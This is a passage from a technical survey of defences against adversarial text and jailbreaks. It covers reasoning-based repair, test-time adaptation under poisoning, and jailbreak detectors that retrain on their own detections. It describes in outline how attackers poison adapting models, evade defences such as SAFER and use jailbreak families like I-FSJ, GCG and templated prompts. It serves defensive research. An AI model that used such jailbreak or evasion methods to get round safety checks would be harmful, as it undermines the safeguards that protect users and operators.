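An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, although the prompt worked much less well on o1-preview. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign, because at all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Perhaps the model got stuck in unproductive loops,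 or the attacks that confused it most also took it longest to think about.

### ExplainableGuard: asking for a repair and a reason

*ExplainableGuard*, published in November 2025, uses a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to produce its repairs and explanations. The prompt has the model check in a fixed order, first for odd characters and misspellings, then for unusual or inserted words, then for strange sentence structure and hidden commands, and finally for shifts in meaning. The defender needs no attack examples, but each check targets a known kind of attack.

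The target was GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then. The attack, PromptAttack, prompts a language model to alter a text so that its label changes, and a stronger version adds examples of successful alterations to the prompt. The data sets were SST-2, IMDb, RTE (pairs of sentences where the first may imply the second) and QQP (pairs of questions that may be duplicates).

| Data set | PromptAttack, success before → after | With examples, success before → after |
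|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% → 40.9% | 75.2% → 48.6% |
| RTE | 34.3% → 13.2% | 36.1% → 10.3% |
| QQP | 21.5% → 18.6% | 17.3% → 14.0% |
| IMDb | 38.7% → 30.1% | Not tested |

The defence works well on RTE, but on SST-2 at least 40% of attacks still succeed after a large reasoning model has inspected every word. The IMDb percentages are consistent with a test on 93 reviews, in which case the improvement would be eight reviews. The experiment also used stored attacks rather than attacks made against the complete system. The paper acknowledges that LLAMOS, an earlier system that cleans text with a language model, protects SST-2 better, and presents the explanations as its main contribution.

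Two people rated the explanations for 40 repaired texts. They scored the explanations 4.1 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.0 for those from a version without step-by-step reasoning. For 72.5% of the texts, at least one rater would have trusted the system with similar inputs. But all 40 were successful defences, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation would help anyone notice a wrong repair.

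### "Hate" becomes "love"

One published example is an IMDb review of a film about child abuse. The reviewer calls it sad and touching, complains that the ending is unbelievable, and finishes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." ExplainableGuard changes "hate" to "love". Its explanation describes "hate" as an adversarial substitution designed to invert sentiment analysis, and cites the positive tone of the rest of the review.

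The repair is probably right, because "Except for that" follows a complaint and so should introduce praise. But the explanation relies on the general tone instead of this clue, which is dangerous when the text is clean. A customer who writes "The soup was hot, the waiter was kind and I hated every minute" may mean exactly that. People write mixed reviews, change their minds halfway through and use sarcasm. A rewriter that makes every review consistent would delete the sentence that contains the verdict and give a confident reason for doing so.

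The example is also a poor test of robustness. Replacing "love" with "hate" reverses the sentence's meaning for a human reader too, so the altered review does not meet the usual definition of a perturbed input, and GPT-3.5-turbo could defensibly label it negative. In another example, the attack adds "unfortunately" to the end of a favourable review and the defence removes it. Such changes raise the attack success rate before the defence is applied, and reversing them lowers it afterwards, but the defender has to guess what the writer meant.

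The evaluation covers only attacked inputs, so it does not measure how much the rewriter damages sincere text. An attacker might even exploit the rewriter by surrounding a complaint with enough praise that the system "corrects" the complaint. As with Mask-Defense, an operator could have a person check any repair that changes the label. The explanation would then help that person find the disputed word, even if its account of the attacker's motives was wrong.

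### The price of thinking

The ExplainableGuard paper calls the system's delay prohibitive for busy services that need immediate answers, but gives no timings. A rough calculation shows why, assuming a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. BERT, with 110 million parameters, needs about 13 billion operations to classify a 60-token news item. QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, needs about 800 times as many for the same item if it writes 100 reasoning tokens, the shortest limit in Wu and colleagues' tests, and nearly 80,000 times as many if it writes 16,000, the longest.

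Longer reasoning also increases the delay, because a model writes it one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, 16,000 tokens take two minutes and 40 seconds. In the RTD-Guard tests, BERT took 3.6 milliseconds per news item, or 14.4 with the detector.

A large model can be worth the money as a detector. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra caught 95% of inserted instructions and 64% of phishing messages, with false positive rates that rounded to zero. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, caught 30% and 52%, and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless texts.

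An operator could also use the reasoning model only on suspicious texts. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens per text, at $10 per million tokens. Checking all 10,000 news items in the stream from the RAPID section would cost about $100. Checking only the 1,088 or so that RTD-Guard flags would cost about $11 and avoid delaying the rest. Since most of the flagged items would be clean, the results would depend mainly on how often the reasoning model leaves clean text alone.

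## CTTA-T: updating a text classifier from a stream that may contain attacks

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model's parameters or stored statistics, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. These changes can affect later answers, unlike a reasoning model's working, which is discarded after each answer. Researchers developed test-time adaptation to cope with natural changes in the input. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may later receive restaurant reviews, or text full of speech-recognition errors. Adaptation can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it also trains the model on every input, including an attacker's.

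### Learning without labels

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, tries to make the model more certain about the new inputs. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for label $j$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels are equally likely. For each batch of inputs, Tent changes the model slightly to lower the average entropy.

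It changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network on a steady scale. Such a layer turns a value $z$ into

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. Tent takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch instead of the training data, and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce entropy. A related family of methods treats the model's own label $\hat{y}$ as if it were correct and minimises $-\log p_{\hat{y}}$. Such a label is known as a pseudo-label.

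Neither formula contains the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives a complaint an 80% chance of being favourable. Let $s$ be the lead of "favourable" over "unfavourable" in log-odds, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and $s = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The slope of the entropy is $-s\,p(1-p) \approx -0.22$, so a step that lowers entropy increases the lead. With a step size of 1, applied directly to $s$, three steps have this effect:

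| Steps | Favourable (wrong) | Unfavourable (correct) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.36 |

By the method's own measure the model has improved, although its error is now harder to reverse.

On a typical attacked text, the model might give the wrong label a probability of only 55%. Compared with the step at 80%, entropy loss then produces a step less than a quarter as large, but pseudo-label loss produces one more than twice as large. A model that learns from its own labels therefore learns most from texts just past the decision boundary, unless it ignores low-confidence labels.

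### Why one input teaches so little

A single value is its own mean and has zero variance, so a layer that normalised a feature using only that value would give the same result for every input. Image classifiers avoid this because each feature has a value at many positions in the picture, but the mean and variance still describe one picture rather than the new conditions. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, point out that even a large batch has this problem when nearly all its inputs belong to one class.

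BERT and similar models largely avoid the problem because their normalisation layers compute the mean and variance across the numbers in a single vector, so they need no batch. However, a wrong label does more harm when the model learns from one text at a time, because it determines the whole update. In a batch of 64, it is only one of 64 terms in the average, and correct labels may offset it.

An operator can limit the harm by restoring the original model after each input. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, call adaptation to a single input *episodic* and adaptation that draws on earlier inputs *online*. Episodic methods usually learn from many altered copies of the input. TPT, for example, uses 64 views of each image and took 0.44 seconds per image in the paper's tests, compared with 0.07 for the unadapted model.

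Resetting protects later users because nothing from an attacked input remains, but it does little for the attacked input itself. Sheng and colleagues prepared attacks against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified 1.8% of the attacked images correctly with no adaptation and 1.9% with TPT. ZERO, which takes a vote among the most confident predictions on altered copies of an image without updating the model, reached 37.7%. The vote provided the protection, much as it does in randomised text defences.

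In the same benchmark, online methods, which carry changes forward, generally did better than episodic ones on clean images from specialised collections, such as flowers and cars. So an operator who resets after every input may lose some accuracy in return for safety.

### A teacher, a student and a changing stream

CTTA-T, short for "continual test-time adaptation for text understanding", carries its changes forward. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, designed it for text whose subject, language or quality keeps changing. It has no access to the original training data or to past and future inputs. It runs two copies of the model, a student that adapts quickly and a teacher that changes more slowly:

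1. Both copies process the text. The student's prediction is the answer the user receives.
2. If the entropy of the teacher's prediction is 0.4 or less, that prediction becomes the student's target. Otherwise, the system runs the teacher several more times with random parts switched off. It discards the text as training material if the runs disagree too much, and otherwise shifts the target towards the labels they agree on.
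3. The student takes one step towards the target by reducing $-\sum_y p_T(y)\log p_S(y)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.
4. The teacher moves part of the way towards the student: $\theta_T \leftarrow \alpha\theta_T + (1-\alpha)\theta_S$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters.
5. The system restores a random selection of the teacher's parameters to their original values.

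The weight $\alpha$ in step 4 depends on how much the text has changed. The system tracks the main directions in which the texts' vectors vary. If a new kind of text rotates these directions, $\alpha$ falls and the teacher takes more from the student.

Liu and colleagues tested this on question answering with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. They gave it sequences of 7 or 11 tasks, including questions with keyboard, translation and speech-recognition errors and questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over six sequences. The second model had extra training for robustness before deployment.

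| Method | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Tent | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| CoTTA, an earlier teacher-student method | 39.1% | 53.9% |
| SAR, which learns only from selected inputs | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| CTTA-T without step 5 | 47.6% | 55.7% |
| CTTA-T | 55.9% | 59.4% |

CTTA-T improved on the unadapted model by 1.6 points and 1.0 point. All six rival methods in the study, three of which are in the table, did worse on average than the unadapted model, and so did CTTA-T without the random restoration. Its success therefore seems to come more from undoing bad updates than from making good ones. The weighting in step 4 added only half a point to the standard model's score when the restoration was in place.

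On a stream of reviews in several languages, a BERT classifier's average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.7%. These averages are calculated from the seven published columns, which do not match the paper's own averages of 70.9% and 73.4%. About three quarters of the gain came from Japanese reviews, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 59.3%. On the other six sets, it rose by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

Some methods were very sensitive to task order. On the same 11 tasks, with no attacker involved, Tent scored 36.0% in one order and 8.3% in another. Each wrong label made another more likely, until the model gave nearly the same answer for every input. CTTA-T's scores varied by about a tenth of a point across the three orders.

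Liu and colleagues define the problem as learning from one current input, but they ran their experiments in batches of 16. XLM-RoBERTa doesn't need a batch for normalisation, so the method should run on single inputs, though its updates would probably be less steady. It is unknown how much of the 1.6 points would remain.

Without any adaptation, the general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57.3% of the questions with an exact match, while CTTA-T averaged 57.6% over its two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and an attacker cannot change the answers that later users receive from a frozen model.

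### What the filter would do with an attack

Liu and colleagues built CTTA-T for natural change and did not test it against attacks, but some of its components might still help. If an attacked text lies close to the decision boundary, switching off random parts of the teacher may change the predicted label, and the system would then discard the text.

But this check applies only when the teacher is uncertain. The published threshold is an entropy of 0.4, which with two labels corresponds to a probability of about 86%. If the teacher wrongly labelled the complaint with 80% confidence, the label would be checked, but at 90% confidence it would be used to train the student without a check. If the operator kept the published threshold, an attacker could therefore avoid the check by continuing the search past the decision boundary.

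The random restoration would gradually undo the damage to the teacher. If the system restored each parameter with a probability of 1% per step, half of the altered values would be gone after 69 steps. But a steady stream of attacks could alter more values, and the restoration does not act directly on the student, which gives the answers.

### OriTTA: fixing the targets in advance

OriTTA, which Hwang and colleagues published in October 2026, learns from single images without relying so heavily on the model's current predictions. It uses the fact that adaptation leaves the classifier's last layer unchanged, so each class keeps the same region of feature space. A corruption such as fog only moves an image's features away from the right region.

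Before deployment, OriTTA creates one artificial image per class by adjusting pixels until the model is as confident as possible. It uses these images and the last layer to choose a centre for the feature space, and places an ideal point for each class at a fixed distance from the centre. OriTTA learns from a real image only if the image's features lie in a cone around the predicted class's direction and are among roughly the closest fifth to that class's ideal point. The update moves the features closer to that direction.

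OriTTA also stores one recent image for each class and regularly pulls the stored images back to their ideal points, so that classes that have not appeared for a while do not drift. If the current model assigns too many of the stored images to the same class, OriTTA restores the original model.

Hwang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on 15 kinds of corruption, one image at a time. OriTTA averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for the best competing method and 24.1% for Tent. On foggy images, OriTTA reached 59.0% and Tent 1.5%. Over 100 runs on fog, some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs, while OriTTA never did. This is strong evidence that learning from single inputs can work, but it covers only images and natural corruptions.

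A text version would need a replacement for the artificial images, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can. A few typical texts for each class might work. The features of unfamiliar text would also have to shift in the orderly way that OriTTA relies on, and a new language may disturb them more than fog disturbs the features of a photograph.

The stored images would also be a weak point under attack. OriTTA stores an image if the model is confident enough, and keeps the model's first label for it. An image that the model confidently mislabelled would serve as the example of the wrong class until another input replaced it, which could take a long time for a rare class.

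### When the update takes too long

Adaptation takes time, and most comparisons ignore it. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured what remains of the benefit under hard deadlines, under a penalty that grows with delay, and under a fixed budget for extra computation. For hard deadlines, they multiply the share of inputs the system serves in time, $\alpha$, by its accuracy on those inputs:

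$$U = \alpha \cdot \bar{a}_{\text{served}}$$

One study compared nine methods on corrupted photographs in 240 timed tests. The method that won most often without a time limit lost 211 of the timed tests.

CTTA-T took 43 milliseconds per input, compared with 32 for the unadapted model. If questions arrived every 32 milliseconds and the service dropped any it could not handle, CTTA-T would serve about 74% of them. At 55.9% accuracy, it would answer 42 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 54 for the unadapted model. If questions arrived every 50 milliseconds, CTTA-T would not have to drop any. Most text services would queue the excess questions instead of dropping them, but the queue would keep growing while questions arrived faster than CTTA-T could process them. CTTA-T answers each question before it updates, so the update delays the next user, not the current one.

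### How an attack reaches later users

An attacker who alters a review can change only that review's label if the classifier is frozen, but if the classifier adapts, the review can also alter the model that handles everyone else's text. This blurs NIST's distinction between evasion and poisoning, because the deployed model is still learning.

The two-label example shows how this can happen. Suppose $\beta$ in a normalisation layer feeds directly into the lead of "favourable", and the step size is 0.1. Each copy of the wrongly labelled complaint then raises that lead by about 0.022 for every later text. Before the attack, the classifier gave another, unaltered complaint the correct label with 52.5% probability, a margin of 0.10. After five copies of the attack, it gives that complaint the wrong label.

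Genuine complaints that the model labels correctly push $\beta$ the other way, so the harm depends on the balance between these complaints and the attacks. A long run of genuine favourable reviews would push $\beta$ in the same direction as an attack, so a model can collapse even without one.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate this kind of attack, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They worked with images and mainly used a faster route, through the batch's mean and variance. If three clean inputs have values of 1, 2 and 3 for some feature, their mean is 2 and the third input is above average. An attacker who adds an input with a value of 10 raises the mean to 4, which puts all three clean inputs below average and changes how the network processes them, even though the inputs themselves are unaltered.

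With each of six adaptation methods, an attacker who put 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 corrupted photographs could make the model give a chosen benign image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials. Twenty malicious images raised Tent's error rate across all the benign images from 45% to 75%. The attacker was very powerful because it knew the model's parameters and every other image in the batch. Wu and colleagues weakened the attack, but did not stop it, by mixing the batch statistics with stored ones from training. They left out methods that adapt to each input separately because those methods avoid the risk, though they are usually less accurate.

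These figures do not apply to a BERT classifier, because its normalisation layers never mix one text with another. An attacker could affect the predictions for other texts only through the updated parameters, which is slower. The attacker would also have to use real words instead of setting pixel values freely, which should make an effective attack harder to find.

### Clean accuracy on a contaminated stream

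The natural way to measure this harm is to adapt a model on a mixed stream and score only the clean inputs. Sheng and colleagues did this for image methods that learn from one input at a time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.4 to 1.9 points for five of eight methods, counting two versions of one method separately. Without adaptation, accuracy was 55.9% with or without attacks in the stream, because the model was frozen.

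Adaptation raised the five methods' accuracy by only 1.6 to 3.1 points on a clean stream, so the attacks removed at least 47% of each gain even though they caused small losses. Two methods ended slightly below the unadapted model. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store attacked images in memory and then use them as examples of the wrong class.

For three of the five methods, most of the loss in accuracy came from a single set of satellite photographs, where one method's accuracy fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. The attacks were meant to get the altered images themselves misclassified, so an attacker who tried to damage the memory might do much more harm.

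*Beyond Clean Data* (2026) uses the same design for time series, which are measurements taken in sequence. Its streams mix clean inputs with attacks, random noise and other contamination, and it too scores only the clean ones. Nothing in the design is specific to pictures, so it would suit text just as well.

### Learning from several versions of each input

Koziak and Guo (2026) propose a remedy called SAFER in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. It makes four random variants of each image, always including some blurring or smoothing, and compares the feature vectors of all five versions. It drops the version that agrees least with the others and weights the rest by how much they agree. Tent or another method then learns from the combined prediction instead of the prediction for the original image.

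They trained models on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, including attacked images. MedBN is an earlier defence that replaces the batch mean with the median, so that a few malicious images have less influence.

| Method | No attacks | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
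| No adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

A frozen model's accuracy on a half-attacked stream is about midway between the other two columns, as expected (58.6%, against a midpoint of 58.8%). Tent's is 3.5 points below its midpoint, so mixing the inputs itself lowers Tent's accuracy. With SAFER, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points.

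Tent beats no adaptation by about five points on a clean stream and loses by about the same margin when half the images are attacked. If accuracy changes linearly between these two cases, Tent stops outperforming no adaptation when about 24% of inputs are attacked. A method like CTTA-T gains less on clean text, so a smaller loss from attacks would cancel its benefit.

MedBN did not help here, but these attacks were a poor match for it. *MedBN* (2024) addresses malicious images that lower accuracy on benign ones in the same batch, while Koziak and Guo's attacks mainly made the model misclassify the altered images themselves. Ordinary JPEG compression worked nearly as well as SAFER on the half-attacked stream, so most of the benefit came from blurring away the perturbation before the model learned from the image.

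SAFER failed against an attacker who knew about it. The attacks in the table came from a separate model, and the attacker had no access to the deployed one. When Koziak and Guo let the attacker average over SAFER's random variants while designing each image, accuracy on attacked paintings fell from at least 80% to between 13% and 18%. With more averaging, it fell to 6% or 7%. Changing how SAFER combined the variants made little difference.

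### What a text version would need

SAFER as published cannot run on single inputs, because it measures agreement across a batch of 64. To do so, it would need to measure agreement among one input's versions, for example by the angle between their feature vectors, which a variant of SAFER already uses for another purpose. Running a forward and a backward pass on each of five versions would also take about 15 times as much computation as one classification, if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass.

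Text has no equivalent of blurring, so the system would need random rewriting, with synonyms or refilled blanks. A classifier could then learn only from texts whose label survived rewriting. None of these studies tried this, or adapted a text classifier on a stream that contained attacks. (Some chatbot defences take the opposite approach and learn from the prompts that a detector has flagged.)

A stricter filter would also make adaptation less useful. Slang, a new subject or a second-language writer's phrasing can make a clean text's label unstable, and an ageing classifier has the most to learn from these texts. If the filter rejects them, the model will keep learning from text it already handles well. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem on their question-answering stream, where learning only from confident predictions worked worse than using no filter.

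## Test-Time Immunization and JailbreaksOverTime: learning from detected attacks

A text classifier that adapts to its inputs should ignore suspicious ones, because their correct labels are unknown. For a chatbot, however, the defender knows that the right response to a jailbreak is to refuse. Detected jailbreaks can therefore be added directly to the training data, so that the system has trained on an example before the next attack of the same type arrives. The weak point is the detector, because its mistakes also enter the training data.

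In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made the early case for this approach, arguing that since no defence stops every jailbreak, developers should try to block a whole class of jailbreaks soon after seeing the first few. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and trained an input filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. A filter trained without the imitations let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% for one trained with the full set.

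Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could recognise a jailbreak after it had succeeded. They also warned that a fast response is not enough if a single harmful answer can do serious damage. Two systems from 2025 go further by learning from their own detections.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, modelled their system on the way a body becomes immune to a disease after catching it. It works as follows:

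1. The chatbot answers the request as usual.
2. The system adds a special token to the end of the conversation. Yu and colleagues trained this "gist token" to summarise whether the answer is harmful. A small classifier reads the chatbot's internal state at that token and gives a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "harmful", the system stores the prompt together with a standard refusal. It also stores two examples for the detector: the prompt with the harmful answer, labelled as a jailbreak, and the prompt with the refusal, labelled as safe.
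4. The system trains a small set of added parameters in the chatbot's last 15 layers to produce the refusal. It mixes in ordinary questions and answers, 40 at a time, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse everything. It also gives the detector further training.

The detector's original training data contain no jailbreaks, only undisguised harmful requests, ordinary requests, and both harmful and harmless answers. Some of the harmful answers follow harmless questions, so the detector has to judge the answer rather than the topic. Judging the answer helps a defender who doesn't know the attack type, because a request can be disguised in many ways, but an answer useful to the attacker usually has to contain the forbidden information in readable form.

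The detector takes the chatbot's state at a middle layer as input, and step 4 changes only later layers. Training the chatbot to refuse therefore can't change the detector's input.

The published procedure returns the answer even when the detector flags it, so the first few attacks succeed by design. An operator could withhold flagged answers instead, but users would then see nothing until the answer was complete.

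### Immunity from two detections

The main test on text used I-FSJ, an attack that relies on very long prompts full of examples. Half of the requests in the stream were attacks and half were normal. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, a chatbot from 2024:

| Defence | Attack success | Normal requests refused | Harmful answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 0.2% | n/a |
| SmoothLLM, best of three settings | 57.4% | 6.4% | n/a |
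| Test-Time Immunization | 1.0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Same, but with detection at the final layer | 12.7% | 19.7% | 1.5% |

In the second half of the stream, no attacks succeeded against Test-Time Immunization, even though its detector had a true positive rate of only 40%. The detector looks for harmful answers, so attacks that the chatbot refuses don't count toward that rate. The percentages fit a stream of about 520 attacks in which five succeeded and the detector caught two. Apparently those two detections were enough to teach the chatbot to refuse the rest.

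This was partly luck, because without further training the detector caught only 18.2% of the harmful answers. At that rate, the first detection comes after five or six successful attacks on average, but about one time in 20 the detector would miss the first 15. Yu and colleagues suggest that the detector struggled with the length of the prompts, which averaged 3,061 tokens, while the instructions in its training data averaged 13. On the older LLaMA2-7B, the same design caught every harmful answer, and attack success fell from 99.2% to 2.6%.

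The last row of the table shows what can happen when detection and training interfere. This version reads the final layer, which the training changes, and it refused almost a fifth of normal requests. Its figures are consistent with about 66 successful attacks, of which it detected one. One attack can't explain that much refusal, so it probably learned mostly from normal requests that it had flagged by mistake. Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to the shared parameters, which is likely, but this version also lacked the gist token, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

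### Other attacks, mixtures and varied prevalence

Every attack in that stream used the same method and the same conspicuous format. A chatbot can become immune to such a stream by learning to refuse the format, so the 0% in the second half is evidence only about one repeated attack.

Yu and colleagues tested changing attacks only on chatbots that read images, using two methods that hide a harmful request in a picture. After a chatbot had learned from the simpler method and stopped learning, the more complex one still succeeded 84.3% of the time, down from 99.8%. Learning from the more complex method gave complete protection against the simpler one. So immunity to one attack doesn't always extend to another, and a new attack may succeed several times before the system learns to stop it.

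The system resists attacks much better if it keeps learning. When the attacks switched from the simpler method to the complex one and back again, their success rate was 1.4%, then 6.6%, then 0%, so the chatbot had retained its defence against the simpler method. In another test, 300 attacks of each kind arrived mixed together, and Yu and colleagues report that attack success still fell to a very low level with little effect on normal requests. They also found that protection and detection stayed stable when they varied the share of attacks in the stream. This is useful to a defender who doesn't know how common attacks will be, although most flags would still be wrong if attacks were rare enough.

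The only other test on text used GCG, which adds a string of odd tokens to a request. Attack success on LLaMA2-7B fell from 21.5% to 7.7%, and refusals of normal requests rose from 0.2% to 2.7%. This result is much weaker than for I-FSJ. None of the tests included an attacker who knew the chatbot was learning.

### What immunisation costs

On LLaMA2-7B, a request took an average of 7.18 seconds without the detector and 7.21 seconds with it. The detector adds little time because the chatbot has already processed the conversation and needs to process only one more token. Self Defense, an earlier method that has a language model inspect each answer, took 36.13 seconds.

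The complete system took 5.49 seconds, less than the undefended chatbot, because a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer. Half of the requests were attacks, so the time saved would be very small for a service that receives few attacks.

The 5.49 seconds include an average of 0.67 seconds for training, but the system trains only after a detection. The published rates imply about 15 detections in 1,040 requests, so each update probably took around 45 seconds. An operator would have to run these updates on separate hardware or make other users wait.

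### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) leave the chatbot unchanged and update a separate detector that reads prompts. A service can retrain a small detector every week, whereas retraining a large chatbot is slow and expensive. To study how jailbreaks change, they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, all dated between February and December 2023.

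The benign requests came from real users of a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, after the researchers had discarded most of the candidates as mislabelled or unsuitable. The other 3,000 are partly a simulation. They use 76 templates from a website where visitors voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates, imitating either a novice, who picks whatever is popular, or an experienced user, who follows trends. If $v_i$ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for template $i$, the two kinds of user choose it with probabilities

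$$P_{\text{novice}}(i) = \frac{\max(v_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, 0)}, \qquad P_{\text{experienced}}(i) = \frac{\max(dv_i/dt,\, 0)}{\sum_j \max(dv_j/dt,\, 0)}$$

The researchers then combined each template with a harmful request. The result reasonably approximates how jailbreaks spread, but it isn't a record of what attackers sent.

The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month and then left alone rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Piet and colleagues explain that developers train their chatbots against known jailbreaks, so the ones that still work look less and less like the old ones. Even a 5.5% miss rate matters, because a universal jailbreak works with almost any harmful request.

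### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the detector is too expensive for a large service, so Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels. They first trained it on one month of human-labelled prompts. Each week after that, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, added these to the training data as if every label were correct, and retrained the detector.

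At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training reduced the average miss rate over the period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%. In the final month, the fixed detector missed 5.5% of attacks, while the self-trained one missed 0.3%. The self-trained detector did equally well when retrained once a month.

This is surprising because Tent's confident errors reinforced themselves until the model collapsed. One difference is that the human-labelled month stays in the training data, which gives the detector a fixed reference. Another is that the detector makes few mistakes. An average week in this data set has about 90 jailbreaks and 460 benign requests, and at the reported error rates the detector would mislabel fewer than one of them.

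The method stops working well when the labels get worse. The next table gives miss rates at a 0.3% false positive rate for detectors that started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

| Retraining | With the detector's own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With so little initial data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining it at intervals of a month or more was almost useless.

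Attempts to save money had similar effects. Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. These uncertain prompts have the most wrong labels, though they should also be the most informative. In another experiment, they froze most of the model and trained only its last step. Self-labelling then raised misses from 3.6% to 4.4%, while human labels reduced them to 0.1%.

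### Gradual change and sudden novelty

A simplified example shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose a detector gives ordinary prompts a score of 0 and jailbreaks a score of 10, and flags anything above 5, the midpoint. Jailbreaks then become more like ordinary prompts, and their score drops by one point each week. After six weeks they score 4, and a fixed detector misses them all.

Now suppose the detector moves its threshold each week to the midpoint between the groups it has just labelled. In the first week the jailbreaks score 9, so it labels them correctly and lowers the threshold to 4.5. In the second week they score 8, and the threshold falls to 4. By the sixth week, when they score 4, the threshold is 2.5 and the detector still catches them. The old detector can label the new jailbreaks as long as each change is smaller than its margin for error.

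If jailbreaks drop from 10 to 4 in one week, the detector labels them all as ordinary. Retraining on those labels then teaches it to treat similar prompts as harmless, which is worse than learning nothing. Infrequent retraining has the same effect as fast change, because several weeks of change build up before each update.

Piet and colleagues tested how the detector handles a sudden change, using two automated attacks absent from the data set, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If 100 GCG prompts had arrived in one week, about 88 would have entered the training data labeled as benign.

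New kinds of prompts can also cause false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector from the Chinese security company Sangfor. When a new style of role-play prompt appeared, the detector flagged 66.9% of the harmless examples. When people began asking for help with gambling, which it had not been trained on, it missed 57% of the harmful requests. Retraining a detector on its own labels would have meant using both kinds of error as correct training examples.

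The change in Piet and colleagues' data may be gradual partly because of how they built the dataset. They drew 3,000 jailbreaks from 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, each time with a different harmful request. A detector that recognises a template the first time is very likely to recognise it again. Real users rewrite and combine templates, which could make the change less orderly. Piet and colleagues also use a mild threat model, limited to single prompts written by people who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

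### Testing whether a prompt unlocks other requests

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for attacks that look like nothing in the training data. It relies on what a universal jailbreak does, which is to make a chatbot answer many different harmful requests:

1. A moderation program checks the chatbot's answer. The process continues only if the answer looks harmful, which spares the service from testing every prompt.
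2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
3. The system combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. The moderation program counts how many different categories of harm appear in the ten answers. If there are at least five, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

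Counting categories instead of harmful answers avoids a common error. Sometimes the test model answers the original request every time instead of the substituted one. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they belong to one category, so the prompt scores 1. An ordinary harmful request that got an answer should also score low, because without a jailbreak the test model should refuse most of the substitutes.

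Active monitoring needs no labelled jailbreaks and no training. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, with a false positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of those it missed had failed or contained a harmless request. It did far better than the self-trained detector on the unfamiliar attacks. The table counts only prompts that produced a harmful answer.

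| Attack | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
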